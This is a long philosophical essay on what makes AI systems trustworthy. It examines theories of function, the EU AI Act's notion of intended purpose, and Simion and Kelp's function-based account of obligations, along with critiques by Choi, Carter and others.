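One solution is to relativise functions to people. Writing fake messages would then be the chatbot's function for the fraudster but not for the developer or the shop. This removes the contradiction, but it leaves no single answer to whether the chatbot is malfunctioning. A second solution is to let designers and deployers overrule users. But users often find good purposes that no designer thought of, and designers and deployers can disagree. The shop may want the chatbot to discourage refunds, while the developer wants it to explain customers' rights accurately. A third is to count only established uses, such as those that many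 people share and expect. This gives plausible answers, but a use usually becomes established because the thing has proved good at it, so the theory would again depend on a history of success.

The selected-effect theory handles the lone fraudster more easily, because a single attempt at fraud plays no part in why the chatbot exists and so gives it no function. If training rewarded refusals, refusing may itself be a function. But harmful uses can also become functions. If criminals keep copying a model because it writes convincing fake messages, deceiving people becomes a selected-effect function of those copies, even if the original developer built the model for poetry.

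Simion and Kelp recognise both design functions and selected-effect functions, and give selected-effect norms priority when the two conflict. The chatbot that criminals copy makes that priority harder to defend.

### Chance copies and ordinary ones

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical double of him, known as Swampman. Swampman raises the same problem as Millikan's accidental double, who has no selected-effect functions. The equivalent for AI is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained tumour detector, weight for weight. If the detector has a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, a match is as likely as correctly predicting 16 million coin tosses in a row.

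Nobody expects it to happen, but a hospital could run the random file and find exactly the same tumours. A doctor could not tell from any test of the two files which came from training. Yet on the selected-effect theory, finding tumours would be a function of the trained file only. This matters more for Simion and Kelp than for a biologist, because a system with no function would also have no function-based obligations to meet.

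Theories based on intentions face a version of the same problem. The random file has no design function, because nobody designed it. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, holds that something is an artefact of a certain kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make an artefact of that kind. On this view the random file isn't a tumour detector, and Juvshik offers several explanations of why people might mistake such accidental objects for artefacts. The file also has no deployment function while it sits unnoticed on a disk, but it acquires one as soon as a hospital starts using it to find tumours. So the selected-effect theory and the deployment theory disagree about the file only once somebody adopts it.

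Millikan's reply that her definition concerns what functions are, not what people would say about strange cases, also applies to the random file. Defenders can add that a selected-effect function is supposed to explain why something exists. In the trained detector, the edge-detecting weights are there because responding to edges improved its answers. In the random file, the same weights are there by luck, and their usefulness doesn't explain how they got there. If a function consists in that explanation, the random file should have no function. A doctor who only wants to know whether the file will find tumours can test it without a theory of functions.

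This reply is convincing if functions only explain why things exist. It is less convincing if they also determine how a system ought to behave, because a hospital that uses both files would surely hold them to the same standard, and under the deployment theory it has a reason to do so.

Real networks almost always have a history, but they acquire it in different ways. An ordinary copy inherits its functions from the original. A developer can also produce an identical file by repeating the training run with the same random start and the same examples in the same order, on suitably controlled hardware. This second file is not a copy, but its own training shaped it in the same way. A randomly generated file could match it number for number and still differ from it in its functions.

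Developers also "distil" networks, training a small student network to reproduce a larger teacher's outputs. Suppose a scan shows a tumour, but the teacher mistakenly gives "tumour" a probability of only 10%. If the student gives it a probability of p, a common loss is

−0.1 ln p − 0.9 ln (1 − p)

The loss is about 0.33 for a student that repeats the mistake, with p at 0.1, and about 2.08 for one that correctly gives the tumour 90%, so training would push the second student back toward the mistake. The student's training therefore selects for agreement with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. Finding tumours could still be one of the student's selected-effect functions if the developers tested several students against confirmed diagnoses and released the best.

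Retraining a network for a new task changes its functions gradually. If developers adapt a tumour detector to find broken bones, much of its ability to find tumours may survive for a while. On a theory that counts only recent selection, that ability is no longer a function unless something in the new training maintains it. The network's deployment function can change much faster. If a hospital goes back to using the adapted network to find tumours, that becomes its deployment function again the same day, however badly the network now performs it.

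### Trained to predict, deployed to answer

In the conference paper's example, people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions. Answering them is its deployment function, even if it was trained only to predict the next word.

Suppose the chatbot runs on the network that matched its training texts by giving "Canberra" a 70% probability and "Sydney" 30% as the capital of Australia. If the chatbot's software picks each word at random according to these probabilities, the chatbot will wrongly answer "Sydney" three times in ten, even though the network is predicting text perfectly. If the software always picks the most probable word instead, the chatbot will answer "Canberra" every time, although the network's weights and their history are the same.

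A network can also perform one of the two functions and fail at the other without saying anything false. Someone asks it for the capital of Australia, and it continues with "What is the capital of New Zealand?" This may be a good prediction, since quiz questions often follow one another, but it is useless as an answer. Fine-tuning reduces the mismatch, but a falsehood that raters could not check may still meet the standard set by the training history while failing the one set by the deployment.

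Deployment also affects what a network's internal states represent. If training on encyclopedias gives a network a state that corresponds to Canberra, that state could represent the city or only what writers tend to say about capitals. The next-word loss depended directly on what the writers said. But a user who wants the right answer cares about the city, and tracking what encyclopedias say helps only because they are correct. The state's deployment function is therefore more plausibly to carry information about the city. If every encyclopedia were wrong about Australia's capital, a state that matched them perfectly would misrepresent it, although the state would still help to predict text.

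*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses designers' intentions to explain how a chatbot's sentences can be true or false. It opposes Steffen Koch's argument that names in a model's output refer to people and things because training links the model to the writers who used those names. Through such a link to other speakers, a person who has only overheard a conversation about Botticelli can refer to him, even while believing that Botticelli is a kind of pasta. The paper replies that training uses the writers' sentences only as data about which words follow which, so training doesn't pass a name on as a conversation does.

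The paper argues that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false because its designers succeeded in building something to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat that displays the right temperature displays a truth, although it intends nothing. Likewise, a bank's computer can send one message to a father named Samuel and another to his son of the same name, at an email address they share. Each message refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank had either man in mind. The general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers are enough to determine which man each message refers to.

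The thermostat is a simpler case than the chatbot. Its designers chose a sensor that responds to temperature and connected it to the display. A chatbot's designers may have wanted true answers, but they also wanted answers that people would like, and they didn't arrange the connection between each sentence and its subject. The account also makes truth depend on what the product is for. If a company uses the same network to write novels, a sentence saying that a train leaves at eleven is presumably not meant to state a truth, so it need not be false when no such train exists. That seems right, since human novelists aren't lying when they write such sentences.

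History matters even on this account. The paper concedes that an accidental duplicate of a language model, which nobody had trained on people's writing, would not state truths. The designers' intentions succeed because they use texts that people wrote to communicate. A plausible view of chatbots therefore uses history to explain how their words became connected with the world, and deployment to explain why a false answer is a failure of the chatbot.

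### Intended purpose in law

Regulators have a practical reason to consider what people want from an AI system, because they have to decide whom to hold responsible and for what. The European Union's AI Act, which classifies AI systems by risk, relies on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends for it, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under this definition, a chatbot's intended purpose doesn't depend on its training history or on the aims of a fraudster who uses it.

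But an AI system may change a great deal after its provider has stated its purpose. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asks when a retrained system is still the same system. Ferrario's theory builds on work by Massimiliano Carrara and Vermaas, and treats two AI systems of a kind as the same if they have:

- the same techno-function, meaning the technical task that people designed them to perform;
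- the same trustworthiness criteria, such as accuracy and fairness; and
- compatible levels of success in meeting those criteria.

On this theory, function alone isn't enough to explain what an artefact is. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, likewise deny that functions can be the main basis of such an explanation.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies the theory to the AI Act, which requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". One example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of disease among older people changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Its accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. On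 Ferrario's theory, unless the original documents allowed for such changes, the old system has probably stopped existing and a new one has taken its place, even though the function, sorting patients by priority, has not changed.

The 2026 version of the theory requires the *same* level of trustworthiness at both times. Taken literally, this has the strange consequence that a system can never become less trustworthy, because any decline would replace it with another system. The 2025 version avoids this by requiring "compatible" levels, provided that a noticeable decline can still count as compatible.

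Ferrario's other example shows that an intended purpose can be as indeterminate as a selection history. An airport authority considers two face-recognition systems from the same vendor that are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs much more. The officials consider them the same system for border control, because passengers have to queue anyway and the extra speed makes no difference. The vendor considers them different. "Identifying travellers" fits both systems, while "identifying travellers within a second" might fit only one, much as a frog's visual system might be for detecting flies or for detecting small, dark, moving things. Ferrario recommends that providers state the intended purpose in more precise and testable terms. A provider can do this by rewriting a document, but a developer who found the same ambiguity in a training history would have to retrain the system.

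## How can trustworthiness be derived from functions?

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems build on an older list. As Ferrario recounts, an expert group that advised the European Commission named seven requirements of trustworthy AI:

- human control and oversight;
- safety and technical soundness;
- privacy and careful handling of data;
- transparency;
- fair treatment of everyone, without discrimination;
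- benefit to society and the environment; and
- accountability.

*Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) gives another list, of eight characteristics, based on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also includes safety, privacy, fairness and accountability, but it lists explainability and transparency separately and leaves out the environment.

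Simion and Kelp object that even a list that sorted every system correctly would not explain why its items belong on it, for example why it includes explainability but not transparency. A list without a rationale may only describe familiar examples of trustworthy AI. People who use it might rely on an unfamiliar system that has all the listed properties but isn't trustworthy, or reject a trustworthy one that lacks some of them. Simion and Kelp also doubt that such lists can distinguish trustworthy systems from merely reliable ones.

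The first objection is slightly unfair to the European list. According to Ferrario, the expert group derived its seven requirements from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. But these principles are also a list, and they don't explain why a system that meets them would be trustworthy as well as ethically acceptable.

### Goodwill and good character

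Philosophers have offered more unified accounts of trustworthiness, mostly with people in mind. For Annette Baier, trustworthy people reliably meet their commitments out of goodwill toward those who trust them. For Nancy Potter, trustworthiness is a virtue, a character trait that makes people dependable in taking care of what others entrust to them.

Simion and Kelp reject both accounts as too human-centred. A self-driving car presumably has neither goodwill nor good character, so on these accounts it can't be trustworthy, however well it drives. Yet people ask whether particular cars and factory robots are trustworthy, and some seem to be while others don't. Simion and Kelp also cite Simon Blackburn's remark that we often trust others without knowing much about their psychology, as long as we suppose that they have the traits to get the job done. This remark supports them less than it seems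 to, because someone who trusts an unfamiliar plumber may know nothing about the plumber's motives but still assume that the plumber has some.

In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Fei Song defends the goodwill account by applying it to the people around a machine. On this view, trustworthy AI requires those people to be trustworthy, but the machine only has to be reliable. In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), Kelp and Simion reply that a network of people and machines can treat a group unjustly even if everyone means well and every machine is reliable, and that nobody should trust a network that does this. They also argue that some AI systems now diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors, and that people who don't trust these systems may refuse to rely on them. This is a practical reason to want an account on which machines can be trustworthy, but it doesn't show that such an account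 is true.

An account that doesn't appeal to motives still has to explain why trustworthiness is more than reliability. Simion and Kelp argue that a trustworthy thing does what it is obliged to do, while something can be reliable without having any obligations.

### Commitments and the badly designed detector

Katherine Hawley had already given an account of trustworthiness that doesn't appeal to motives. Metapsychology's review of her book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, quotes her view that "to be trustworthy is to live up to one's commitments". As Simion and Kelp explain it, this requires being cautious about making new commitments and diligent in keeping old ones.

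Hawley did not mean her account to cover machines. University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* lists buses and chairs among the things that people rely on without trusting. Simion and Kelp adapt her account on her behalf by supposing that a machine has commitments because of its design. For example, a cancer detector is "committed" to finding tumours because its designers meant it to. Some writers on AI have taken up a similar idea. Ferrario describes such commitments as "contracts", typically specified by a system's designers, such as one to keep accuracy above 90%.

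Simion and Kelp object that a design can be bad. They imagine a cancer detector with a design flaw that leaves it unable to recognise even the simplest, most common tumours. It works as its design specifies, so on the adapted account it is as trustworthy as a normal detector. In a worse case, the design includes an instruction that makes the program crash whenever it is shown a common tumour, so on that account the program keeps one of its commitments by crashing.

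To account for people who should have made a commitment but didn't, Hawley argues that taking on a role also commits a person to making the further commitments it requires. Perhaps a machine likewise has some commitments simply because it is a cancer detector, even if its own design leaves them out. Simion and Kelp answer that if a machine's commitments come from design plans, these extra ones would have to come from a plan for cancer detectors in general. There is no such plan, because only particular models and types of model have design plans.

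They also object that Hawley's account is negative, because it lets people be trustworthy by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that refuses every destination breaks no commitments, but it is surely less trustworthy than one that accepts a destination and occasionally fails to reach it.

Both objections assume that the machine is what has the commitments. A defender of Hawley could say that the company made the commitment when it sold the program as a cancer detector. The company would have broken that commitment by supplying a program that misses common tumours, even if the program worked exactly as designed. This explains what is wrong with the bad detector without appealing to functions. However, it implies that the company is untrustworthy and leaves open whether the detector is too.

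### What the definitions require

Simion and Kelp take their own account from *What Is Trustworthiness?*, their earlier paper on trustworthiness in general. The account starts with single tasks.

Under the first definition, which describes the ideal, someone is *maximally trustworthy* to do a task if and only if they have a maximally strong disposition to fulfil their obligations to do it. A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it, as a glass in a cupboard is still fragile. A detector can therefore be trustworthy while it is switched off.

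The second definition makes trustworthiness a matter of degree. The closer someone is to being maximally trustworthy to do a task, the more trustworthy they are to do it.

The third covers plain statements such as "George is trustworthy". Such a statement is true in a conversation if George comes close enough to the ideal for all the tasks that matter there. The threshold for "close enough" depends on the context and has two dimensions. Breadth is the range of tasks that count, and depth is how strong the disposition must be for each of them.

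When a speaker calls someone trustworthy, a label such as "babysitter" helps determine the range of relevant tasks. These include watching and feeding the children for a babysitter, and diagnosing illnesses and prescribing medicine for a physician. The speakers' interests matter too, so a physician's patients may have different tasks in mind from the people who run her hospital. Without a label, the speakers' interests alone determine which tasks count. More than one set of tasks can be acceptable in the same context, so people can be trustworthy in different ways.

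Suppose a cancer detector finds 95% of common tumours and 60% of rare ones, and correctly clears 92% of healthy scans. Simion and Kelp don't say how to measure dispositions, but these success rates can serve as a measure. A hospital that uses the detector to double-check its doctors might only need it to find 90% of common tumours and clear 90% of healthy scans. "This is a trustworthy cancer detector" would then be true at the hospital. A clinic without a radiologist also needs the detector to find rare tumours. If the clinic requires 90% on all three tasks, the same sentence is false there, because the detector finds only 60% of rare tumours.

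Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, reads Simion and Kelp as holding that a system is trustworthy to do a task only if it has an obligation to do it and a strong enough disposition to do it. Kelp and Simion's 2024 reply confirms this reading. They conclude that a system without the relevant function is not trustworthy to do the task, because it has no obligation to do it. Requiring an obligation rules out systems that never breach one only because they have none. A cancer detector, for example, has no obligation to play chess. If that made it trustworthy to play chess, Simion and Kelp would face the same problem as Hawley does with the car that makes no commitments.

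### Knives with two sets of norms

For an AI system, the obligations come from its functions. Kelp and Simion use the heart to show how a function can set more than one standard. A heart ought to beat at a certain rate, and if it does so while properly connected to blood vessels, it ought to pump blood. The same applies to social practices. In Simion and Kelp's view, the practice of telling people things persists because it has given hearers knowledge. This works reliably only if speakers know that what they say is true, so a speaker who asserts something without this knowledge does not follow the practice properly. This does not settle whether an "ought" of this kind is an obligation.

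An ordinary knife has both a design function and a selected-effect function, so two sets of norms apply to it. The design norms require it to work as its designer intended, and the selected-effect norms require it to work in a way that reliably cuts in normal conditions. The two sets usually agree, because designers usually intend their knives to work in a way that succeeds in cutting. But if a designer chooses a metal so soft that the blade folds against a carrot, the knife may match its design in every detail and still fail the selected-effect norms.

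Simion and Kelp hold that selected-effect norms override design norms when the two conflict. They use this rule to explain what is wrong with the badly designed cancer detector.

### Two detectors that work as designed

Suppose detector A finds 95 of 100 common tumours, while detector B's designers built it to miss them all. Both work exactly as their designers intended, so the adapted commitment account ranks them equally. Simion and Kelp reach a different verdict:

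1. A and B both belong to the type "cancer detector".
2. Cancer detectors continue to exist partly because earlier ones found tumours, including common ones.
3. Finding common tumours is therefore a selected-effect function of both A and B, and both have an obligation to do it.
4. A has a strong disposition to meet this obligation, and B has none.

A is therefore highly trustworthy to find common tumours, and B is not trustworthy to find them at all. If we measure the disposition by the share of tumours found, A falls 5 percentage points short of the maximum and B falls 100 points short.

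But A's five misses might not be failures. Simion and Kelp say that something works properly when it works in the way that reliably *enough* performs its function in normal conditions. If the five tumours were too faint for a properly working detector to find, A may have worked as it should on those scans, and could be maximally trustworthy at 95%. Simion and Kelp's definitions don't settle whether a detector's obligation is to find each tumour or only to work in a way that usually finds them.

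The argument depends mostly on its second premise. If B had been the first cancer detector ever made, only its design norms would apply, and B would meet them perfectly.

The override rule contributes less than it seems to, because A would still rank higher without it. B would meet its design norm but breach its selected-effect norm, while A would meet both. Simion and Kelp themselves explain the comparison by saying the normal detector meets more of its obligations. If the designers had merely forgotten about common tumours, B's norms wouldn't even conflict, because nothing in the design would require B to miss them.

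Suppose a third detector, C, has the same design as B, but a programming slip prevents the harmful instruction from running, so C finds 95 of 100 common tumours. C meets its selected-effect norm but breaches its design norm. With the override rule, the breach doesn't count, and C is as trustworthy as A for finding common tumours. Without the rule, C could rank below A for departing from a harmful design. A doctor would get equally good results from both detectors, so the rule gives the more sensible ranking in this case.

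### Sorting the list of properties

Simion and Kelp can now explain why a property belongs on a list. It belongs on the list for a given type of system if having it is part of being disposed to meet that type's function-based obligations. For example, safety belongs on the list for self-driving cars if such cars persist partly because they get people to their destinations unhurt. Choi, who otherwise criticises the account, counts this unifying rationale as a strength.

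The list can therefore vary from one type of AI system to another. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people whose mortgage applications fail need to know why to improve their scores. They argue that many diagnostic systems are obliged to give patients much less explanation. The function of an explanation is to produce understanding, and no amount of explanation would give a layperson much understanding of a complicated diagnosis.

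On Simion and Kelp's account, though, applicants' need for reasons is not enough to create an obligation to give them. Explaining scores must also be part of what the designers intended, or part of why credit scorers continue to exist. Lenders may have kept using these systems only because the systems predicted who would repay. If so, a scorer that gives no reasons breaches no selected-effect norm, however badly applicants need them. If courts had banned scorers that gave no reasons, those still in use would exist partly because they explained their scores, and they would have the obligation. Simion and Kelp call the obligation plausible but don't supply the history it requires.

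The diagnostic example also depends on who receives the explanation, because a doctor may understand one that a patient can't. Ferrario notes that people consider detailed, comprehensible explanations critical for medical AI in intensive care but less important for spam filters. If hospitals abandoned diagnostic systems whose results doctors couldn't check, explaining results to doctors could be a function of the systems that remained. This is consistent with Simion and Kelp's claim, because their claim is about patients.

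The account supplies the missing reasons behind the existing lists, but it also implies that some items don't belong on them for certain systems. If neither hospitals nor designers have ever cared how much electricity a cancer detector uses, saving electricity is not among its functions, and wasting it would not make the detector less trustworthy. The European expert group, however, presumably included environmental well-being because the environment matters, whether or not protecting it has helped any AI system to survive.

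### Choosing the type

The argument about detectors A and B began by assigning both to the type "cancer detector", but a thing can belong to several types. A dull knife is a bad knife and may be a good theatre prop. Suppose a medical school buys detector B to teach students not to depend on software. The students read scans with B's help and have to catch the common tumours it misses. B does this job perfectly, although its design has not changed.

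Simion and Kelp can partly deal with this by judging trustworthiness relative to a label. "B is a trustworthy cancer detector" is false, while "B is a trustworthy teaching aid" may be true, just as George may be a trustworthy babysitter but an untrustworthy physician. This works well when everyone agrees on a label and on what it covers.

Agreement is harder to reach when types are nested. Ferrario points out that the functions of AI systems can be described at any level of detail, and each added detail picks out a narrower type. At the broadest level, a medical risk calculator, a dating service's matching program and military targeting software are all predictors. "Finding tumours in scans" is much narrower, and "finding rare tumours in scans" is narrower still. If B's maker calls it a rare-tumour detector, and such detectors have persisted only because they found rare tumours, B has no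 selected-effect obligation to find common ones. The verdict against B then no longer holds, even though the program is the same.

An object's history rules out some of these labels. For a selected-effect theorist, the present members of a type exist because of what earlier members did, so fitting the same description isn't enough to make things a type. If B's maker copied ordinary cancer detectors that had survived because they found common tumours, renaming the copy doesn't change where it came from. But one object can have several lines of descent, as when a prop knife owes its shape to kitchen knives and its blunt edge to earlier props. Even a single line of descent can fit both a broad description and a narrow one.

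The relevant type might instead be the one under which the maker offers the product. A hospital that bought B as a cancer detector could then complain about the missed tumours, while the medical school could not. These results are right, but they seem to depend on what the seller told each buyer, which is very like a commitment in Hawley's sense. Simion and Kelp would still have one advantage over the adapted commitment account, because cancer detectors share a history, though not a design plan, and that history could explain what a cancer detector ought to do. A commitment would still explain why B in particular ought to do it.

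### Is the override rule argued for?

Simion and Kelp give two reasons for letting selected-effect norms override design norms. The first is that for things with functions, performing the function reliably takes priority, and following the selected-effect norms achieves this. The second is that later designs tend to adopt whatever way of working has proved more reliable.

The first reason is persuasive when the designer's intended end matches the one in the selection history and only the means differ. The designer of the soft-bladed knife wanted it to cut but designed it badly, so it makes sense to judge the knife by whether it cuts. But a designer can also want a different end. The maker of a prop knife wants it *not* to cut, and a blunt edge achieves that reliably. Here, "performing the function comes first" doesn't settle which function comes first. Answering that it is the selected-effect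 function assumes the override rule instead of supporting it.

The second reason describes what designers usually do, but that doesn't show that the older norm has authority until they do it. Designers also change ends on purpose, sometimes for the better. Suppose some tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient, while treating them would. Earlier detectors flagged every tumour, and hospitals kept buying these detectors because they found so many. A developer then designs a detector to ignore the harmless tumours, and it does so perfectly. Under the override rule, the new detector violates a norm that the old ones met, so it is less trustworthy to find tumours, even though patients are better off with it.

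Simion and Kelp could reply that the function was always to find *dangerous* tumours, since flagging harmless ones didn't benefit patients. But flagging harmless tumours did benefit the companies that sold the detectors, and it is part of why hospitals kept buying them. Simion and Kelp could also reply that the norm will change once hospitals prefer the new detector because it flags fewer harmless tumours. But the first patients would still be relying on a system that, under the override rule, falls short of its obligations because it is an improvement.

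One could defend the priority of history more radically by following Eaton, who rejects theories based on makers' intentions, denies that current uses or capacities determine an artefact's function, and proposes Millikan's historical account instead. If that is right, there are no separate design functions to override. But Simion and Kelp need design functions to account for new inventions. Without them, the first cancer detector could not have been trustworthy to find tumours, unless it acquired functions in training. In their 2024 reply, Simion and Kelp keep both kinds of function. They require systems to work in the way that people "designed or selected" them to, and do not rank one kind above the other.

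## Do functions create obligations that a machine could betray?

Simion and Kelp need AI systems to have obligations, and they derive those obligations from functions. A heart that has stopped beating shows how much this step has to achieve. Someone might say that the heart:

- is working badly;
- ought to be pumping; or
- is obliged to pump.

These claims differ in strength. The first means only that the heart is malfunctioning. "It ought to be pumping" describes how things should be, but it needn't place a requirement on anyone. A crooked picture ought to hang straight, for example, but any duty to straighten it would fall on whoever looks after the room, not on the picture. "It is obliged to pump" places a requirement on the heart itself.

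The idea that a thing can work badly is enough to distinguish a trustworthy tumour detector from something that merely behaves regularly, such as a cloud that brings rain every afternoon. Simion and Kelp want more than this, because they apply a single account to people and machines. A friend who keeps a secret meets an obligation in the full sense. If "obligation" means only a standard of correct working when applied to machines, the account covers both cases by using one word in two senses.

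### The navigator

Choi argues against function-based obligations by imagining a person whom a bioengineer created to navigate vehicles. The bioengineer gave her a mind set on navigating for her whole life, and her skill at it has kept her alive. Yet she has no obligation to navigate. Programmers likewise built a satellite navigation device to navigate, and it has survived because it does so. Choi concludes that neither its design nor its survival obliges it to navigate.

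The case doesn't quite fit the selected-effect theory, because the navigator has no predecessors. Suppose instead that the bioengineer's family has made navigators for a hundred years, each time copying the ones who navigated best. On Millikan's account, the newest navigator then has the function of navigating. If she would rather be a gardener, she still does nothing wrong by becoming one.

A defender of Simion and Kelp could say that the navigator has an obligation to navigate, but her right to choose her own life outweighs it. A device has no such right, so nothing would outweigh its obligation. But someone whose obligation is outweighed usually still owes something to the person it was owed to. Someone who breaks a promise because they stopped to help an injured stranger still owes the other person an explanation, while the navigator owes nobody an explanation for taking up gardening.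 Lacking a right to refuse doesn't create a duty either, since a stone used as a doorstop has no right to refuse and still isn't obliged to hold the door.

The example also separates the three claims about the heart. If the navigator's sense of direction fails, it is working badly, and perhaps it ought to be working, but neither of these obliges her to use it.

Choi looks for a further premise that would turn a function into an obligation. One candidate is that a navigation device has a positive attitude toward navigating well, since its programmers built it to do that. It would then be incoherent for the device not to navigate. Choi is willing to grant the attitude, but replies that this would make navigating rational, not obligatory. Similarly, a burglar who wants to open a safe but leaves the drill at home is irrational, but has no obligation to bring the drill.

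Another possible premise is that the device has a duty to survive. The third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for example, requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two laws. If the device can survive only by navigating well, a duty to survive would imply a duty to navigate well. One might justify the duty to survive by saying that the device has a duty to benefit people and must exist to do so. But if the only reason to believe in that duty is that programmers built the device to benefit people, the argument is circular, because it assumes that design functions create obligations. One might instead say that an AI system is valuable in itself because it has a capacity such as rationality, and that both people and machines should preserve valuable things. But then a system that will survive anyway, such as an obsolete navigation device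 in a museum, has no duty to work well.

Virtue ethics might ground an obligation more directly. On one version, people ought to exercise their core capacities fully, because this makes them virtuous and so lets them live well. If navigating is a device's core capacity, perhaps the device ought to navigate for a similar reason, whether or not this helps it survive. Choi thinks this argument would yield a moral requirement, but that Simion and Kelp can't use it because they doubt that AI systems can have virtues. Choi allows that a theory on which machines have virtues might succeed, and doesn't claim to have examined every possible premise.

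### Norms and obligations

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, rejects the related objection that if goodwill and virtue are too human for an account of trustworthy machines, the capacity to have obligations is too. Carter grants that people often acquire obligations in ways that require a human-like psychology, for example by making moral agreements. But the account needs only function-based obligations, and Carter thinks the only ways to deny that AI systems have these are to deny that the systems have selected-effect functions or to deny that such functions create norms. Carter recommends doing neither.

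A third option is to accept the functions and the norms but deny that the norms are obligations. Many norms aren't obligations for the things they apply to. A misspelt word breaks a norm of spelling but hasn't neglected a duty. Carter writes that a heart has a function-based obligation to pump blood in normal conditions, and that saying so is no more human-centred than saying that a heart, as a heart, should pump blood. If the two statements mean the same thing, anyone who believes in malfunction should accept both. But then "obligation" adds nothing to "should", and the navigator's lack of any real duty remains unexplained.

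### The GPS that nobody installed

In their 2024 reply, Kelp and Simion answer Choi differently. They say that a thing ought to perform its function when it is functioning normally in normal conditions, and deny that merely having a function obliges it to do so. A car's GPS, for example, has the function of guiding people to their destinations. A GPS that nobody ever installs never guides anyone, but it breaches no obligation, because it isn't in normal conditions. Kelp and Simion say that a GPS installed in a car that nobody ever uses is in normal conditions, but it breaches no obligation either, because it never functions and so never functions normally.

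This seems to release the navigator from her duty. If she sits in a car with a map and says nothing, she is like the GPS in the unused car, which isn't functioning.

But a stopped heart isn't functioning either. If things breach no obligation while they aren't functioning, a heart that suddenly stops in an otherwise healthy body breaches none, even though it has clearly malfunctioned. Kelp and Simion avoid this result by also requiring a heart to beat at a certain rate, which a stopped heart fails to do. They then need to explain why the unused GPS doesn't breach a similar requirement to run. The natural explanation is that functional norms also cover when a thing should work. A heart should beat all the time, but a GPS only needs to give directions when a driver asks for them.

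The navigator then has a duty to navigate after all. Her maker meant her to spend her whole life navigating, and her predecessors were useful because they navigated whenever someone needed them. So when a driver asks the way and she says nothing, she is like a stopped heart, not a GPS that nobody has switched on. Anyone who defends the reply must therefore accept either that not functioning excuses the stopped heart too, or that the navigator has a duty to navigate.

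Even if her duty begins only once she starts work, it need not come from her function. Suppose she offers to guide a driver through an unfamiliar city and then carelessly sends him the wrong way. She has plausibly failed in a duty, but the duty came from her offer and his reliance on it. A passenger who had no function of navigating, but had learned the streets from a book, would have had the same duty after making the same offer.

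The 2024 reply does not retreat from the 2023 paper on malfunction. The 2023 paper already tied malfunction to normal conditions, and an uninstalled GPS is outside them, so it wasn't malfunctioning on the earlier wording either. But in 2023 Simion and Kelp also defined trustworthiness in terms of a system's obligations *to do* a task, and Choi had good reason to read an obligation to navigate as an obligation to perform the function of navigating. The later paper rejects that reading.

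Kelp and Simion also change how they state the requirement. They now say what "ought to be the case", as one might say that a picture ought to hang straight. They still call such requirements obligations of the GPS, but they don't give the explanation Choi had asked for, of how a statement about what ought to be the case becomes an obligation that the GPS has.

Simion and Kelp could stop using the word "obligation". A trustworthy machine would then be one with a strong disposition to work as it should, and the ranking of good and bad tumour detectors would stay the same. The navigator would no longer be a counterexample, because they would no longer be claiming that functions create obligations. But they would lose their single account of trustworthiness for people and machines, and they would have to explain why a machine that works as it should is trustworthy and not merely reliable.

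### Doing more than duty requires

Choi also asks why only obligations should count toward trustworthiness, since some acts are supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. Suppose one device is obliged to navigate, and another isn't but does it just as dependably. The second device seems at least as trustworthy to navigate, yet on Simion and Kelp's account it isn't trustworthy to navigate at all. Choi thinks an artificial general intelligence could be like the second device, because it could acquire from its surroundings helpful functions that nobody designed and that don't explain why it exists.

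Kelp and Simion reply that most views of supererogation still include an obligation. Some philosophers deny that any act goes beyond duty, and others accept a duty but add an excuse or a permission not to carry it out. Kelp and Simion also compare two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker each week. Parents might reasonably prefer that nursery, but it isn't more trustworthy. If it served more fruit instead, it might be more trustworthy, but only because moral and social norms already require nurseries to feed children well.

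The nursery example is convincing, but it doesn't carry over easily to Choi's devices. People who run nurseries have moral duties that can explain why the fruit matters. On Simion and Kelp's account, a machine's obligations come only from its functions, so no general duty to be helpful could explain why the second device's navigating matters. Simion and Kelp would do better to question whether the device lacks the function. If it learned to navigate from feedback, it may have a function on Shea's definition, and therefore an obligation on their account.

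### Disappointment and betrayal

When people fail to meet an obligation, those who trusted them may feel betrayed. In a passage that Choi quotes from *What Is Trustworthiness?*, Kelp and Simion describe Ann, who usually buys her morning coffee at the local shop. If she doesn't one morning, others may be disappointed, but they have no right to feel betrayed, because she had no obligation to buy it there. So a machine that has obligations and fails to meet them should be able to betray people.

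Fei Song, who defends the goodwill account, considers this result unacceptable. Song holds that trust belongs to the network around an AI system, not to the system itself. *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI* (Song 2024) describes a network that needs reliable technology, people of goodwill, and well-established social systems for using AI.

Some critics who deny that AI can be trusted appeal to more than goodwill. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) compares three kinds of account of trust. On rational accounts, trusting someone is just predicting from their record that they will do something. AI systems can meet this standard, but Ryan considers it a standard for reliance rather than trust. Affective accounts require the trusted party to be moved by the fact that others are counting on them, and machines are not moved in this way. Normative accounts require the trusted party to understand what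 others have entrusted to them, to be free to refuse if it is wrong, and to be capable of deserving blame for failing. Ryan denies that AI systems meet these conditions and adds that calling them trustworthy diverts attention from the responsibility of the people who build and use them.

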